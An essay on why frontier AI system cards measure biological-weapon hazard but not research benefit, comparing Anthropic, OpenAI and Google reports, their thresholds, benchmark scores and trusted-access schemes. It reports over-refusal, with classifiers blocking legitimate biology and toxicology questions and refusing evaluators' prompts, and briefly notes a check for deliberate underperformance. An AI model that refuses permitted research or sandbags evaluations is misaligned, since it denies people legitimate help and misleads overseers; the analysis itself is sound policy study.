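# Why frontier AI capability reports quantify biological hazard but not benefit

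## What a frontier model report is and how it treats biology

A model report, also called a system card or model card, is the document in which an AI company describes how it tested a new model and what safeguards it put in place. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and reports on them usually include tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The same model may also be good at designing proteins or finding the mistake in a failed experiment. Developers often publish benchmark scores for that kind of work too, but they do not estimate how much the model would improve research or health.

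### Who publishes the reports and what they contain

Most frontier developers publish model reports, but the level of detail varies a good deal. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers companies that already led in openness about biology and chemistry tests. Some other companies had released no report for their flagship models, or had written too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

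A report normally comes out with the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra appeared on September 3, the day of the release. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) added dated notes and an appendix to the full system card.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example of a long report. It has more than 200 pages and covers seven areas: catastrophic risk, cyberattack skills, the handling of harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's own possible welfare, and general capabilities. The chemical and biological weapons tests take up about sixteen pages near the front, and the scores on life-science research take up five near the back. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also used outside evaluators, whose findings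 it considers when deciding whether to launch.

A report like this draws on two other kinds of document. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published set of rules for which capabilities require which safeguards. A risk report gives a developer's overall judgement of the risk from its models, and is published periodically rather than with a particular release. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and shares it with its board. So in September Anthropic mostly had to explain how Mythos 5.1 changed the assessment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

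### From a test score to a safeguard

Capability thresholds link testing to safeguards. Each threshold describes a level of ability that triggers stronger protection once a model may have reached it. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, applies to a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI has a comparable tier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected coming models to reach it, and that the worry was that they could help people with little or no scientific expertise.

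Testing for CB-1 combines human judgement and automated scoring. Specialists in biological and chemical defence try to get useful help from the model, then rate that help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means it offered the kind of rare insight only a world-leading expert could give. The automated tests give the model tasks and questions in virology. For each test, Anthropic sets a score that it will treat as notable. On one multiple-choice test, that score is the human expert average, about 22%.

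There is no formula for deciding from these results whether a model has passed CB-1, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed because it is generally more capable than earlier models that the company had already conservatively treated as having passed.

The verdict brings a package of safeguards with it:

- classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers as they happen
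- controls on who can get an exemption from those classifiers
- rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and procedures for closing the gaps quickly
- security against theft of the model itself

With these in place, Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk in this category to be "low, but still not negligible".

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, but when the classifiers flag a question about life-science research, Anthropic passes the question to a different model, Opus 5, as Research & Development World reported. Mythos has looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. This kind of arrangement is called trusted access.

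The chain is looser in practice than on paper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next model report, calls borderline threshold decisions "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions come out well, and agrees that the newer model has not reached Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed the answer. Reed and colleagues had found much the same gap a year earlier. None of the three reports they reviewed gave concrete conditions under which the developer would accept that its conclusion was wrong.

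Developers can also apply safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 but still restricted access to some advanced research biology because the model is so capable in the field. The restriction also affects legitimate researchers, which is one reason the missing estimate of benefit matters.

### The vocabulary

Hazard is what a model could contribute to harm if someone misused it, regardless of how likely that misuse is. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, after accounting for safeguards. Drain cleaner is equally hazardous on a nursery floor and in a locked cupboard, but the risk is much lower in the cupboard.

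Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. A chatbot that gives the boiling point of ethanol adds no marginal risk, because chemistry textbooks already list it. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues treat comparison with older technology, such as internet search engines, as an important part of judging a biological model.

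Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Suppose a teacher asks a class to bake sourdough, gives half of them a chatbot and the other half a search engine, and compares the loaves. The difference in quality is the uplift. Researchers run randomised trials of laboratory tasks in the same way. In model reports the word nearly always refers to weapons, but a trial could just as well measure uplift in developing a diagnostic test.

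Benefit is an improvement in research or health that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the model. For example, a clinic benefits if the model helps it get a working diagnostic test in March instead of June. Beneficial capability is the model's score on useful research tasks, such as exam questions about designing diagnostic tests, so it is much easier to observe. A high score is evidence that benefit is possible, but it does not show that any has occurred.

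Dual-use knowledge or skills serve both legitimate research and weapons. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, a model must predict which altered versions of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell will still assemble properly. These viruses do not cause disease, and doctors use them to carry gene therapy into cells. Predicting which shells will assemble helps in designing treatments, and Anthropic runs the test as an early indicator of skills that someone would also need to design a novel weapon.

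A helpful-only model is a test version with its trained refusals removed. If a released model refuses to explain how to dilute household bleach, a tester can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. The helpful-only version answers, so the tester can check its knowledge. Anthropic used such a version for its expert exercises and its automated CB-1 tests because refusals would have lowered the scores. That version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects it was somewhat weaker at science than the released model.

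The opposite problem, over-refusal, occurs when a model blocks a legitimate request, such as a student's question about how yeast cells take up DNA. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology.

### One ability, three quantities

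Suppose a student keeps failing to get yeast to take up a piece of DNA. The student pastes the protocol (the written list of steps) into a chatbot and learns that the heating step has a typo, 4 degrees instead of 42. The next attempt works. This is protocol troubleshooting, and laboratory workers spend a lot of time on it.

Anthropic tests protocol troubleshooting in two parts of the same document. According to Reed and colleagues, the virology test in the weapons section has models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. About 180 pages later, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 70.2% on finding and fixing errors in molecular biology protocols, and lists this among capabilities that support "beneficial applications". The skills overlap heavily, but only the virology result counts towards a threshold or anything comparable.

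What would it take to get from scores like these to the quantities people care about?

Estimating the hazard requires knowing how much the skill would help someone whose protocol was for something dangerous. It would help a lot if failed experiments are what usually stops such people, but much less if they usually fail because they lack materials or equipment. This is a technical question about how weapons are made, and it can have an answer even if nobody is trying to make a weapon.

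Risk depends on facts about the world outside the model: how many people would try to cause harm, how many of them would get past the classifiers, how many of those would then fail at some other step, and how many people a success would hurt. A model with a large hazard can pose a small risk if the safeguards work and attempts are rare, but when the possible harm is a pandemic, even a small probability is a serious concern.

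Benefit depends on different facts, including what people would have done without the model. Suppose a laboratory has 100 failed experiments a year and the model can find the fault in 70 of them (these figures are invented). If an experienced colleague would have found 60 of those 70 faults anyway, the model has rescued ten experiments, plus any time it saved the colleague. Some of those ten would have produced nothing useful even once fixed. The benefit is whatever the rest add to research or health, and the score of 70 contains almost no information about that.

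Hazard, risk and benefit can change separately. If the developer blocks every question about protocols, the underlying model is as hazardous as before, but its risk and benefit both fall. If the developer then opens access to vetted hospital laboratories, much of the benefit may return with only a little of the risk. If a rival gives away an equally good model, the first model's marginal risk and benefit both shrink, though its test scores stay the same. So a reader can't work out the benefit from the hazard or the risk.

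### What needs explaining

AI companies talk constantly about the benefits of AI. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement from November, credits the models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Anthropic also describes a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation that includes work on vaccines for polio and HPV. Even the web page for its safety framework opens with the hope that AI will "revolutionize healthcare".

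The reports quantify hazard only in a limited sense. They give test scores and expert ratings and compare some of these with thresholds set in advance. Their final statement about risk is a word such as "low", and none of them gives an expected number of casualties.

The imbalance therefore lies in how developers use the evidence. In the document that supports a release decision, evidence of hazard helps determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, which can change what the company sells and to whom. For beneficial capabilities, the company reports scores but does not estimate the resulting benefit, and no level of expected benefit would oblige it to act. The question is why developers who plainly believe in the benefit, and advertise it, do not estimate it in this document.

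There are four main possible explanations for why these reports quantify biological hazard but not benefit. One is that developers write model reports as safety documents and make the case for a model's usefulness elsewhere. Another is that the rules for releasing a model depend on hazard and safeguards, so an estimate of benefit would not inform any decision. The law may also contribute, if disclosure requirements cover only risk and a published claim of benefit could expose the company to liability. Or the reason may be that benefit is harder to measure, since it arrives late, depends on what many other people do, and can't be estimated without guessing what would have happened without the model.

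## What the reports measure: biological hazard against beneficial capability

All four explanations depend on the imbalance being real, so this section examines its size. Anthropic's September report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is the best place to start because its hazard and life-science sections are both detailed enough to compare.

### Two sections of one report

The hazard section opens with exercises in which specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity developed weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help on the 0–4 scale. Anthropic reports a median of 2 from the biology experts, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic's in-house STEM fellows also took part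 for the first time, and their plans were judged only marginally feasible.

In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

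Anthropic then ran five automated evaluations, each with at least one score that it would treat as notable:

- On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The notable level was anything above 0.80.
- On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, it scored 0.58. The notable level was the expert average of 0.221.
- On DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. The lowest level of concern starts at ten out of ten.
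- On an RNA task, it had to predict how well sequences would perform and then design better ones. It passed the first notable level, the 75th percentile of 57 people who had done the same task. The second level requires the model's average to beat the best of those people, although one of its eight attempts did outscore that person at prediction.
- On predicting which altered virus shells will assemble, it did better than ESM-2, a freely available protein model, and that was the notable level.

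Mythos 5.1 therefore reached a notable level on four of the five evaluations. The first three concern CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and the other two concern CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. The model did notably well on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic still concluded that it had not crossed CB-2, giving more weight to what people had noticed while working with the model. They found that it rarely had ideas they considered new and that it went along with badly framed questions. It also sometimes misreported the findings of real papers and wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

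The life-science section is a list of scores. Mythos 5.1 got 90.3% on data-analysis puzzles that human experts had solved, such as working out which gene someone had disabled, and 44.1% on puzzles the experts had not solved. It got 77.6% and 61.9% on two sets of problems about gene activity in tissues and single cells, and 69.2% on organic chemistry. On three protein benchmarks it scored 49.3%, 46.0% and 49.3%, though the first figure is a rank correlation with laboratory measurements, not the share of correct answers. It scored 70.2% on fixing errors in laboratory protocols and 77.2% on extending a protocol in new directions.

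| | Biological and chemical hazard | Life-science capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 16 pages | about 5 pages |
| Automated tests | 5 evaluations | 10 scores from 6 groups of benchmarks |
| People working with the model | a panel of weapons and virology experts, in-house STEM fellows, and 5 teams in the crop exercise | none |
| Human scores for comparison | expert average in virology; 57 people on the RNA task | none, though one benchmark separates puzzles that experts solved from those they did not |
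| Levels that count as notable | at least one for every automated test | none |
| Effect on the release | CB-1 safeguards stay in place; extra limits on advanced research biology | none stated |

There are more scores for beneficial capability than for biological hazard, but the beneficial scores lack a standard for judging them. Anthropic compares most of its life-science results with those of other companies' models. Mythos 5.1, for example, scores 70.2% at protocol troubleshooting against 56.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison doesn't show how often a working biologist would have spotted the same errors. There is also no threshold at which a beneficial score would affect the decision to release the model.

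The hazard section, by contrast, compares the model with people and with earlier Claude models but gives no scores for rival models. A reader would need those scores to judge marginal risk.

The best evidence of how useful Mythos 5.1 is to a scientist is in the hazard section. Reviewers there called the model a very reliable partner for reviewing literature. They also caught it making scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and giving figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, and those who didn't carried them forward. A laboratory deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know all of this, and none of it can be worked out from a score of 69.2% in organic chemistry. Anthropic collected these observations to judge whether the model could stand in for a scarce weapons expert, and it made no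 comparable study of people using the model for ordinary research. (It has published laboratory results from a protein-design campaign against 15 targets, but in a separate post, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.)

### The reports on Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4

Anthropic's next model report, from November, includes a figure closer to an estimate of benefit. The hazard section again includes exercises in which teams had 16 hours to complete a research task, this time on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare earths. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, a less capable Claude model, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

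Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the graders were right, each team saved about thirteen working days. An estimate of benefit needs this kind of comparison, but this one is weak because the graders were guessing and no control teams worked without the model. None of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, either. Still, Anthropic produced an estimate of research time saved and used it as evidence of hazard.

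OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has eight current biology evaluations, four for each of two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

| Test | Threshold | Level OpenAI set | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
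|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |
| AAV capsid packaging prediction | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 | – |
| SHP2 protein function prediction | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
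| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell-entry screen | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

For the last three tests, the scores are the better of two that OpenAI reports, one from Astra and one from a helpful-only version.

Astra passed three of the four High levels and none of the Critical ones, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High and keeps the matching safeguards. To set the levels, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs for the ProtocolQA standard and 12 for the TroubleshootingBench standard, and it surveyed 14 outside experts about the last three Critical tests. It admits that the Critical levels are preliminary and hard to set.

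Every score in that section counts as evidence of hazard, including some from outside testers. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asked Astra's helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reproducing published results is ordinary scientific work, and a research group might well see that score as a reason to buy the model. OpenAI also reports results on HealthBench, which tests how well a model handles conversations about health. In late September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly.

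The evidence from Google is thinner because it comes from headings rather than scores. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives pages 21 to 31 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Those pages have eight parts, including threat modelling, assessments against Google's capability thresholds, outside testing, and a check for deliberate underperformance by the model, and none is about benefit. An earlier chapter describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. Google published the safety case for a general audience separately, in Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Four weeks later, Google was offering a newer model to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The headings support only a modest version of the premise,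 that Google organises its assessment of biology around misuse.

The premise that these reports quantify biological hazard but not benefit holds best when stated narrowly. Anthropic and OpenAI measure many useful biological skills. When they assess hazard, they also set thresholds and recruit people for comparison, and the results affect release decisions. Anthropic's separate list of useful skills does not affect those decisions.

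### The same skill under either label

Some tasks in the hazard tests and life-science benchmarks are clearly either dangerous or useful. Evading DNA screening has no obvious use in a hospital laboratory, and sorting cells by type from their gene activity has little to do with weapons. Other tasks could be labelled either way, depending on who is testing and why.

Protocol troubleshooting is the clearest case of a skill counted as both benefit and hazard. Anthropic lists it among its beneficial skills, while OpenAI uses much the same skill as its main evidence about novices and weapons, on the theory that a lack of hands-on laboratory knowledge holds novices back. In ProtocolQA, one of OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold, the model receives a commonly published protocol with a glaring error added, along with a description of the failed result, and must supply the fix. ProtocolQA comes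 from LAB-Bench, a collection of questions about practical biology research. Anthropic included a subset of LAB-Bench in its own hazard tests for Claude 4 Opus, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Predicting the effect of a mutation also appears under both headings. One of Anthropic's life-science benchmarks, ProteinGym Hard, asks a model to rank mutant proteins by how well they work. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold asks a model to predict how single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, affect its function. Velocity Bio, a company that runs laboratory tests for drug discovery, supplied the measurements. OpenAI says that SHP2 is not a biological threat and that the task stands in for skills that could be. It says the skill matters because it "could reduce trial and error in protein engineering", which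 is equally a reason to expect benefit.

The Mythos 5.1 report classifies the design of new protein sequences as a life-science capability and the design of new RNA sequences as a hazard. Anthropic calls RNA design a hazard because sequence design is an early step in many routes to a weapon. It is also an early step in developing many medicines. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied the task and graded the model by the same rubric it applies to human candidates. The people in the comparison group came from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

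Dyno also supplied the test on virus shells, which both companies use as evidence about novel weapons. OpenAI gives its model 5,000 labelled examples and asks for a ranking, while Anthropic gives no labelled examples from the test set and asks for probabilities. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's threshold and Astra fell short of OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that Mythos is better at the task, because both the tests and the thresholds differ. The companies use different thresholds even on the virology questions they both took from SecureBio. Anthropic uses the average expert score of about 22%, and OpenAI uses about 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score.

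In an exercise Anthropic calls "beneficial red teaming", teams produced plans to protect a food crop. The exercise appears in the hazard section because it tested whether generalists with a model can match rare specialists, which is close to the definition of CB-2. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely closed the gap. That finding is worrying in a weapons assessment, but it would be very good news for a country short of plant pathologists.

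This practice can reasonably be defended. A harmless subject doesn't invalidate a test, and it is often the responsible choice, because asking a model to design something dangerous would create the hazard the developer is trying to measure. Skill at predicting virus shells is evidence about both gene therapy and weapons, and a safety team asked to assess risk is entitled to draw its conclusion about risk.

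The defence works for each test taken alone, but not for comparing the two sections to judge whether a model is more dangerous or more useful, because part of the difference reflects only which section the company put each task in. That choice can also affect access. Anthropic's extra limits on research biology apply even though the model is below CB-2, so better performance on a task like predicting virus shells can lead to tighter access, and the report has no step at which the same result could count towards wider access.

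### Which version of the model the scores describe

The scores also come from different versions of the model, and most users have access to none of them.

Several of the CB-1 scores and the results of the human exercises come from the helpful-only version, although a summary near the front of Anthropic's report attributes every result to the final model. The RNA tests, virus-shell tests and life-science benchmarks used the final Mythos 5.1. The public gets Fable 5.1, which has stricter classifiers.

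When the report published Mythos 5.1's life-science scores in September, very few people and almost no laboratories could use the model. Research & Development World reported that Anthropic had limited it to selected organisations in the United States, through a verification programme developed with the US government. Anthropic had not published the criteria for joining or named the agency involved. Its launch post for the 5.2 models says it had expanded the programme by November.

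Testing an unrestricted version maksense for a cautious estimate of hazard, because safeguards can fail and a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. The same test is likely to overestimate benefit, which depends on what people can use.

The treatment of refusals has the same effect. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer on its High tests, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the tacit knowledge test, this moved Astra past the 80% threshold. Its correct answers alone gave it 63.33%, and adding refusals raised the score to 90.00%, a difference equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions. The choice also matters for measuring benefit to ordinary users. TroubleshootingBench draws its questions from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories, and OpenAI's cautious hazard figure, which counts refusals as correct, is 63.46%.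 A scientist asking those questions would have got a correct answer 48.44% of the time, or less if the classifiers on the released product had intervened. SecureBio's tests of Astra exclude refusals from the calculation.

Anthropic gives no life-science scores for Fable 5.1, but its figures for Opus 5, the model that takes over when Fable's classifiers intervene, allow a rough estimate of how much worse Fable is than Mythos 5.1 at life science. Opus 5 scores lower than Mythos 5.1 on seven of the ten life-science measures and higher on three. The largest drop is in protocol troubleshooting, from 70.2% to 61.1%. On the unsolved data puzzles, Opus 5 scores higher, with 51.8% against 44.1%. A simple average of all ten measures is 63.5 for Mythos 5.1 and 62.1 for Opus 5. This average is only a crude guide because it mixes different kinds of score, but it suggests that the loss on these benchmarks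 would be small if Opus 5 took over every question and answered it.

That is a point in favour of Anthropic's arrangement, but a limited one. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Switching models halfway through a long analysis could do more damage than comparing separate runs would show. The benchmarks may also miss the work that the classifiers block most. In August, Fable 5 still blocked toxicology as well as virology, according to Constantin. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards. Drug developers need toxicology to find out whether a promising compound is poisonous, but none of the ten scores covers it.

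Outsiders have had trouble measuring the loss. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

Anthropic could run the comparison, and it has done something close to it in other fields. It reported a HealthBench score of 66.7% for Fable 5.1 with the classifiers switched on and Opus 5 answering blocked questions, which is roughly the performance a member of the public would get from the product. It also published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1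 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap by interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

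## Reports written as safety documents, with benefit left to launch announcements

Developers may leave benefit out of model reports because they write them as safety documents. The reports of 2026 fit that description, but the proposal they grew out of assumed that somebody would weigh a model's benefits against its risks before release.

### How model cards became safety reports

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model. They had small, single-purpose models in mind, and their two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Commercial face-recognition systems had worked badly for some groups of people, and nobody had noticed until the systems were in use. A model card would help prevent this by showing prospective users how well a model performed for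 each group and what it was for.

The template has nine sections. One covers intended uses and also lists uses to avoid, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took partly from warning labels on food and toys. The sample card for the smile detector lists describing photographs to blind people as an intended use, but doesn't estimate how much this would help them. Another section has a prompt for risks and harms, where developers should try to identify who might be hurt, how likely that is and how badly. If they can't, they should write that they considered the risks but that these remain unknown. The template has no matching prompt for benefits, although developers could have answered "considered but unknown" there too.

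Near the end of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues write that a card should accompany a model once a careful review has found that "the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks". So they expected developers to weigh benefits against risks before publishing the card, but their template includes no prompt to record what developers found about benefit.

The original card was not much of a safety document either. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardising evaluation reports, criticises it for having no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

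OpenAI moved the format towards risk. It called its 2022 document on the image generator DALL·E 2 "Risks and Limitations", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) credits model cards as an inspiration but is organised around twelve risks, from invented facts to the spread of weapons. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to help it understand those risks, and it warned readers that it had cherry-picked its examples to illustrate safety concerns. The *DALL·E 3 system card* (October 2023) summarises its contents as red teaming (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses), evaluations of key risks, and measures to reduce them.

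OpenAI also explained in the GPT-4 card that it focused on safety challenges "not because they necessarily outweigh the potential benefits" but because it wanted to encourage more work on measuring and reducing risk. On the same page it described its approach to deployment as a balance between minimising risk, "enabling positive use cases" and learning from what happens. Benefit was therefore part of OpenAI's thinking about release, as it was for Mitchell and colleagues, but the published document again covered mainly risk. The explanation documents a motive, though it comes from one company and is more than three years old.

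### What governments asked for

Government requests then reinforced the focus on risk. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains eight pledges. In the sixth, companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model. The heading mentions capabilities, but the listed contents are safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In the eighth, companies promised to support AI research on society's greatest challenges, including the early detection of cancer, but did not promise to report whether that research worked.

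The same text treats biology and cybersecurity slightly differently. Companies agreed to test whether their systems could make it easier to develop or use biological weapons. They also agreed to test for hacking skills, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". The item on biology has no such reminder, though useful and dangerous skills overlap at least as much there.

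Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each. Only the sixth pledge committed companies to making information public, so a company could fully honour the eighth, on society's greatest challenges, without publishing anything about it. However, Wang and colleagues say that companies have weaker grounds for secrecy about research on these challenges than about, for example, their security arrangements.

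The next set of pledges came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 organisations, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, sets three outcomes for companies: managing risk, being accountable for doing so, and being open about how they do it. Benefit appears only in the preamble, as the last item in a list of existing good practices, in nearly the same words as the White House's eighth pledge. The signatories' promise to be transparent covers how they carry out the three outcomes, but not the preamble.

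A team deciding what to put in a model report in 2024 could work from two public sets of pledges, and neither listed an estimate of benefit. Companies were free to include one anyway, and the White House pledges were explicitly a minimum to which they could add. OpenAI's current *Frontier Governance Framework* still groups model reporting with risk assessment, security and incident response.

A scientific review of advanced AI, which governments backed after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, drew the same boundary as the companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), focused on risks and did not try to assess comprehensively AI's "many potential benefits". Yet it warned that policymakers would often have to "weigh potential benefits and risks of imminent AI advancements" with little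 scientific evidence.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping several topics from the year before, including privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They acknowledge that AI is already useful in healthcare and scientific research, and treat this as a reason to manage risk, since misuse and malfunctions could erode trust and slow adoption.

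These editions are evidence that a risk report can leave benefit unmeasured without a commercial motive. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, and an independent writing team had full discretion over its content. The writers had no model to sell, although the outside reviewers included companies that do, among them Anthropic and OpenAI. The report still mentions benefit without measuring it. The comparison has limits, because Bengio's team was informing governments in general, not deciding whether to release a particular product.

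### Where the claims of benefit go

Anthropic discusses system cards and public benefit separately on its transparency page. It says system cards cover benchmark performance, limitations, risks, safety tests and training. Under "Public benefit", it lists partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and a product for life-science researchers. It describes what goes into these programmes, such as money, software and staff time, but gives no figure for any resulting speed-up in research.

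Figures on benefit appear in launch announcements. In its June 2026 post launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic made several claims about life science, all about Mythos 5.

| Claim about Mythos 5 | Who judged it | Compared with what | Method given in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sped up "aspects of" drug design about tenfold | Anthropic, from its own experts' work | not stated | none |
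| Matched or beat skilled people at running protein-design tools | Anthropic | "skilled human operators", number not given | a list of the steps the model carried out |
| Produced strong drug-design candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets | Anthropic | nothing | no definition of "strong" |
| Wrote the preferred molecular biology hypothesis about 80% of the time | Anthropic's scientists, who did not know which model wrote which | Claude's Opus-class models | head-to-head pairs, but no number of scientists or hypotheses |
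| Trained a genomics model that outperformed one 100 times larger | Anthropic | a recent model published in *Science* | none, with publication promised "in the coming months" |

The 80% figure comes from the best-designed comparison, because hiding the source of each hypothesis removes an obvious bias. But it measures what Anthropic's scientists found persuasive, and the comparison is with older Claude models. A laboratory would want to know how the hypotheses compare with those its own staff would propose, and how many turn out to be true.

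Only one item in the group has outside confirmation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 proposed a new mechanism for a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, and that a separate laboratory working on the same problem published a study that supported it. This is good evidence that the model can have a correct new idea, but it is weak evidence of benefit because the other laboratory reached the finding without Mythos 5. At most, the model could have made the finding available sooner.

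The tenfold figure sounds closest to an estimate of benefit, but its value depends on which aspects of drug design went faster and how long they used to take, which the post doesn't specify. If the faster steps normally take ten days in a project lasting several years, the model saves nine days. The count of nine targets out of 14 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many a skilled team would have managed with the same tools but without Claude. The protein-design campaign that Anthropic wrote up separately had 15 targets, so a reader can't simply apply its results to these 14.

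Few readers of the launch post could have tested any of this. Fable 5, the version on general sale, initially passed most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had given organisations working on cyberdefence and infrastructure access to Mythos 5, and expected to add a small number of biology researchers in the following weeks.

Google divides its material in much the same way between the Gemini 4 Argon safety report and the launch announcement for Gemini 4 Carbon.

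The purpose of model reports explains why claims of benefit appear in launch announcements, but not why the benefit goes unmeasured. Companies have every reason to argue for benefit there, yet Anthropic's announcement has no proper estimate of it either. The post gives impressive results and one large multiplier, without showing how much research happened that would not have happened otherwise. Moving these claims into the model report would not supply that measurement.

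### Commercial and reputational incentives

All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had reported what their models could do, which the researchers considered "clearly incentivized by market forces", so lack of interest can't explain why reports don't quantify benefit. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, but missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses. Individual scores are somewhat uncertain because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of them. Still, the companies generally report strengths without much prompting, as one would expect from businesses with something to sell.

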